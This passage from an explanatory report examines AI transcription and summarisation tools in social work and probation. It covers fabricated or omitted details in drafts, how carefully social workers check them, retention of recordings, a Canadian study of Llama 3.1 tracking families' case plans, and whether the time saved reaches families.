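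Even enthusiasts had found errors. One draft described a person as having suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and the social worker removed the passage before filing the note. Other drafts got names wrong, or described the weather or a pet when the important fact was that a child's parents were having distressing arguments. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

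Social workers were responsible for checking the drafts but had no agreed way of doing it. Some read a draft for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. Nobody reported errors in their own finished records, but several were worried about errors they had seen in colleagues' records, which suggests that some workers' checks were less reliable than they believed.

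The interviews cannot show how often this happens, and most councils could not tell either. Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that councils' evaluations tended to measure efficiency instead of the quality of records, although a few councils had done thorough evaluations involving people with experience of care. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

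An earlier evaluation had similarly mixed results. Two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute studied Magic Notes, a widely used transcription tool, with 91 staff in three English councils between April and September 2024. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that staff had to correct inaccuracies and unfounded assumptions, which sometimes took a long time.

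### One home visit, from conversation to record

Suppose a social worker, Priya, spends an hour with a mother, Dawn, and her eight-year-old son, Leo, after neighbours reported shouting. Priya asks whether she may record the visit, and Dawn agrees, though like the parents in the Finnish trial she may not feel free to refuse. For that reason, a council usually relies on its statutory duties rather than consent as its legal ground for keeping such a record. Priya still has good reason to ask, because being recorded can change what people are willing to say. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace team about children who disliked the device because it reminded them of police interviews. Some said they would not use one with someone who had paranoia or schizophrenia.

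Halfway through, Dawn pauses for a long time and says, "I can't go on like this," meaning the arguments. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE, who explains that language models help transcription tools fill in content where the sound is poor or a silence is long. This makes the text more plausible, but also makes invented statements more likely. The software may fill Dawn's pause with words she didn't say, although the silence itself might tell Priya something.

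The software then condenses the transcript under headings the council has chosen. It might turn Dawn's remark into a statement that she has thought of suicide. It will also leave out anything that made no sound. The transcript includes Leo's comment that school was "fine", but not that he looked at the door when Priya mentioned his father.

Summaries can also treat similar people differently. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, from the London School of Economics, reports that words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in AI-generated descriptions of men than of women. The summaries more often omitted women's similar needs or described them in milder terms. Priya could not find this pattern by checking Dawn's note alone.

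Checking a summary thoroughly means reading the full transcript. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute produces 9,000 words, which take 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In two minutes, Priya can read the summary and spot a wrong name, but she is much less likely to notice that something is missing.

If the social worker had typed the note herself, she would have had to decide what mattered. She might have remembered that Leo also said "fine" in the week his father moved out, and begun to wonder about it. When she edits a fluent draft, she checks whether anything on the page is wrong. Bruff described this move from writing records to judging software-generated ones as a big structural change. A Lancet article on similar tools in medicine, summarised in Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies*, also urges caution about adopting them quickly.

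With the old method, a tired social worker typing up four visits at nine in the evening may not reflect much either, and she may have missed Leo's glance because she was taking notes. Priya could keep some of the benefit of both methods by dictating her own observations in the car before she sees the draft. None of these evaluations measured whether the tools change how well social workers think about a family.

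Once Priya approves the note, it becomes part of the council's official record. Data protection law gives Dawn the right to see what the council holds about her and to have inaccurate facts corrected. If she says she never spoke of suicide, somebody has to establish what she did say. But some tools delete the audio within 30 days by default, and a care case may reach court months later. Lefley calls this "potentially a fatal flaw", because the court could not check the disputed sentence. She adds that a parent could also falsely deny a statement that the note records accurately.

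Courts seldom had a recording when social workers wrote notes by hand, so the missing audio alone does not leave Dawn worse off. But the disputed sentence may now come from software, and Priya, who approved it quickly, may not remember the conversation well enough to say whether it is accurate. Keeping the audio has a drawback too, because it preserves an hour of a family's private life. A council could keep it until Dawn has read the note and had time to dispute it, and longer if the case goes to court. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, regulators and people who have been through care proceedings to set the standard together.

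### How carers judged the tools

Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, tested the attitudes of 1,127 carers in England. Each carer read about a social care needs assessment. The researchers varied how the social worker made the notes: by hand, with an AI tool and a later check by the social worker, or with an AI tool and no mention of a check.

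Jed Meers told the CELCIS webinar that leaving out the social worker's check lowered ratings on almost every question. When the social worker did check, carers rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for giving enough information for a fair decision. They rated it lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. A fuller record can support a fairer decision and still make someone feel processed, so an overall approval score would have hidden that the ratings reflect two different values.

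In written comments, most carers accepted the tools on condition that somebody checked the output and people had a proper chance to consent. A minority, many of them older people, rejected AI in social care altogether. The carers were responding to an invented assessment, not their own, and were told that somebody had checked it but not whether the check took two minutes or forty. Their support therefore depends on checks that councils do not yet carry out consistently.

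### Tracking a family's goals in Canada

Language models can also search existing records. A child welfare agency in a large Canadian city was worried that it stayed involved with some families for too long, which intrudes on them and takes caseworkers away from other families. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with the agency to find out whether software could use case notes to track a family's progress.

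The team had 52,748 notes on 720 families whose cases had closed by June 2025. Most families also had a service plan, which sets out activities such as seeing a mediator about custody. The team gave each note and activity to Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The model ran on local computers, so no confidential text went to an outside company. It had to summarise the note and then answer yes or no to whether the summary showed work on the activity.

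To check the answers, one researcher read all 6,031 notes for 100 of the families, 25 from each of four groups based on case length. She consulted two colleagues from the agency about ambiguous notes.

| Length of case | Agreement with the researcher | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes marked as relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
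| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the third group, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 54 per cent of notes. The model reached 72.7 per cent, which is 40 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. It also marked nearly half the irrelevant notes as work on the plan, so a manager relying on it would have thought many families were following their plans more closely than they were.

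Some mistakes had technical causes. If an activity mentioned "support" or a "safety plan", the model tended to accept any note about support or safety. It did not recognise a hospital's initials or a local term for a psychiatric assessment. The researchers had also removed names to protect families, so the model could not determine whether the mother or the father had done what the plan required. A human reader could often work this out from pronouns and context.

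Other disagreements would remain whatever software the agency used. One plan said that the agency would get two separated parents to work with a mediator. The parents did not do so, and their caseworker reluctantly mediated between them so that the children could have visits. The agency's own experts could see how a manager would consider this outside her job, and how a caseworker would consider it part of building the relationship that the plan depended on.

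In the longest cases, notes diverged from the plan because clients' circumstances had changed. For instance, a parent under house arrest could no longer visit a child. A tracker that counted only planned activities would show a caseworker falling behind just when she was responding to a new need. Mol would expect the plan to change too. The agency's staff suggested a use that fits Mol's account, in which the software would detect the divergence and prompt the caseworker to revisit the goals.

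Moon and colleagues did not test this on live cases or set out to build a finished tracker. Their results come from one agency and one small model, and the notes contain only what caseworkers chose to write. The study is good evidence against letting such a model judge whether a family is making progress, but weaker evidence about how useful a search tool would be to a caseworker who knows the family and can open the original note.

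### Where the saved time goes

The largest British rollout is in probation, where officers supervise people serving sentences in the community. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) reports that the ministry's tool summarised more than 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and July 2026, saving about 200,000 hours. The ministry calculated the hours by assuming that each meeting saved ten minutes, and it describes the total as illustrative. The ministry's *Justice Transcribe report* (2026) also states that its yearly forecast is a modelled estimate, not observed time.

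The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, an October 2026 case study, presents the project as a practical example for other public bodies. It puts the potential saving at 450,000 hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* says more than 12,000 probation officers now have the tool, so each would save about 37 hours a year, or roughly 45 minutes a week. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* says practitioners in a pilot with 20 staff reported saving around 11 hours a week. The gap may be partly because social workers write longer documents than probation officers, but it is wide enough to also be a reason to measure time directly instead of asking for estimates.

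The ministry says the tool lets officers spend more time on "meaningful engagement". Its figures count meetings, not what officers did afterwards.

Some of the time saved goes to the workers themselves. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that staff in children's services had been working an average of nine unpaid hours a week. In a pilot of Magic Notes in an adult protection team, the average saving was up to nine hours. If a social worker uses those hours to stop working unpaid, families get no extra time, though they may get a less exhausted social worker. Several people in the Ada Lovelace study said they could now work normal hours for the first time in years. This is a benefit by Gilligan's standard, in which mature care includes the carer.

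Morgan insisted that his council was not trying to save money, but said that some other areas had used the time saved to give social workers more cases. He planned to repeat the study of working time after a year. The repeat study would be better evidence than the pilot, but only about 300 of the 1,100 staff he had trained were using the tool regularly, and they may be the ones it suits best.

Worcestershire County Council has already budgeted for the time it expects AI to save. Eichler (2026) reports in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that the council is consulting on removing the equivalent of 22 full-time posts in social care while AI takes over administrative work. The council, which faces a £98 million budget gap, expects the tool to free 20 to 30 per cent of social workers' time. Its deputy leader says the aim is to transform services, not to remove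 staff. The 22 posts provide 814 hours of work a week, at 37 hours each. If the remaining social workers had to cover all of that work, between 73 and 110 of them would spend all the time they saved on it, leaving none of that time for families.

Kingston Council in London instead turned the time it saved into an efficiency saving to improve its prevention services, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*. This may benefit residents, but not necessarily those whose conversations the tool recorded.

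Larger caseloads can also be consistent with the promise that AI "frees time for care". Suppose 20 social workers, with 20 families each, save four hours each a week. Those 80 hours could give every family 12 more minutes a week, or provide the equivalent of about two full-time social workers for families on a waiting list. Someone concerned only with existing relationships will prefer the first option, while fairness to people who have had no help may favour the second. The council should make that choice openly, because the promise could describe either option.

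An evaluation could settle much of this by recording how many hours staff spend with families before and after they get a tool, and comparing those hours with the hours in similar teams that don't yet have it. The UK government may soon have a chance to do this. In 2025 it tried its own transcription tool, Minute, with 400 users in 22 councils, according to its *Innovation and prototyping*. MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) describes a successor, with continuous checks for quality and bias and a trial that compares results with how councils worked before. The trial can be used to answer the question about care only if it measures contact with families.

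### What better models could fix

Most of this evidence comes from older software. The Turing Institute's trial took place in 2024, the Ada Lovelace interviews in 2025, and Llama 3.1 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer models should make fewer mistakes with names, initials and accents, and councils can instruct them to use respectful language. If families consent to sharing identifiable notes with a secure model, that might also remove the confusion that anonymising caused in Canada. But councils will see these improvements only if their suppliers use the newer models, and LSE's researchers found it unclear which models councils were using.

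The tools are also starting to be used in more serious decisions. The Ministry of Justice's explorer describes a court pilot in which software drafts notes of the interviews behind pre-sentence reports, which help judges choose a sentence. The pilot will assess efficiency, the quality of reports and whether they lead to better-informed sentencing. The ministry has also introduced a transcription tool for judges across the immigration and asylum tribunal, where one wrong word could make a truthful account seem inconsistent.

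Social workers may check drafts less carefully as the tools become more accurate. Someone who finds a mistake every day will keep looking, but someone who has read 500 good drafts in a row probably won't. If social workers missed one serious fabrication per thousand summaries, 1.2 million summaries would leave 1,200 false records. These would look as reliable as the accurate ones, and staff who later searched the files could repeat the false information.

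A better model would not settle who is responsible for those records either. Social workers accept the responsibility as part of their professional ethics, but they did not choose the software, the retention period or the number of visits in a day. A manager who allows social workers five minutes to check the record of an hour's conversation has accepted some errors on their behalf. Bruff asked whether responsibility should also extend to the companies that make the underlying models. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, argues for robust regulation, testing and guidance, so that the burden does not rest on individual diligence.

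The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that councils list the language-model tools they use on the government's public register of algorithms, so that families and courts can know when software may have drafted a record. The Ministry of Justice's explorer still listed the register entry for its probation tool as pending after the tool had summarised more than 1.5 million meetings.
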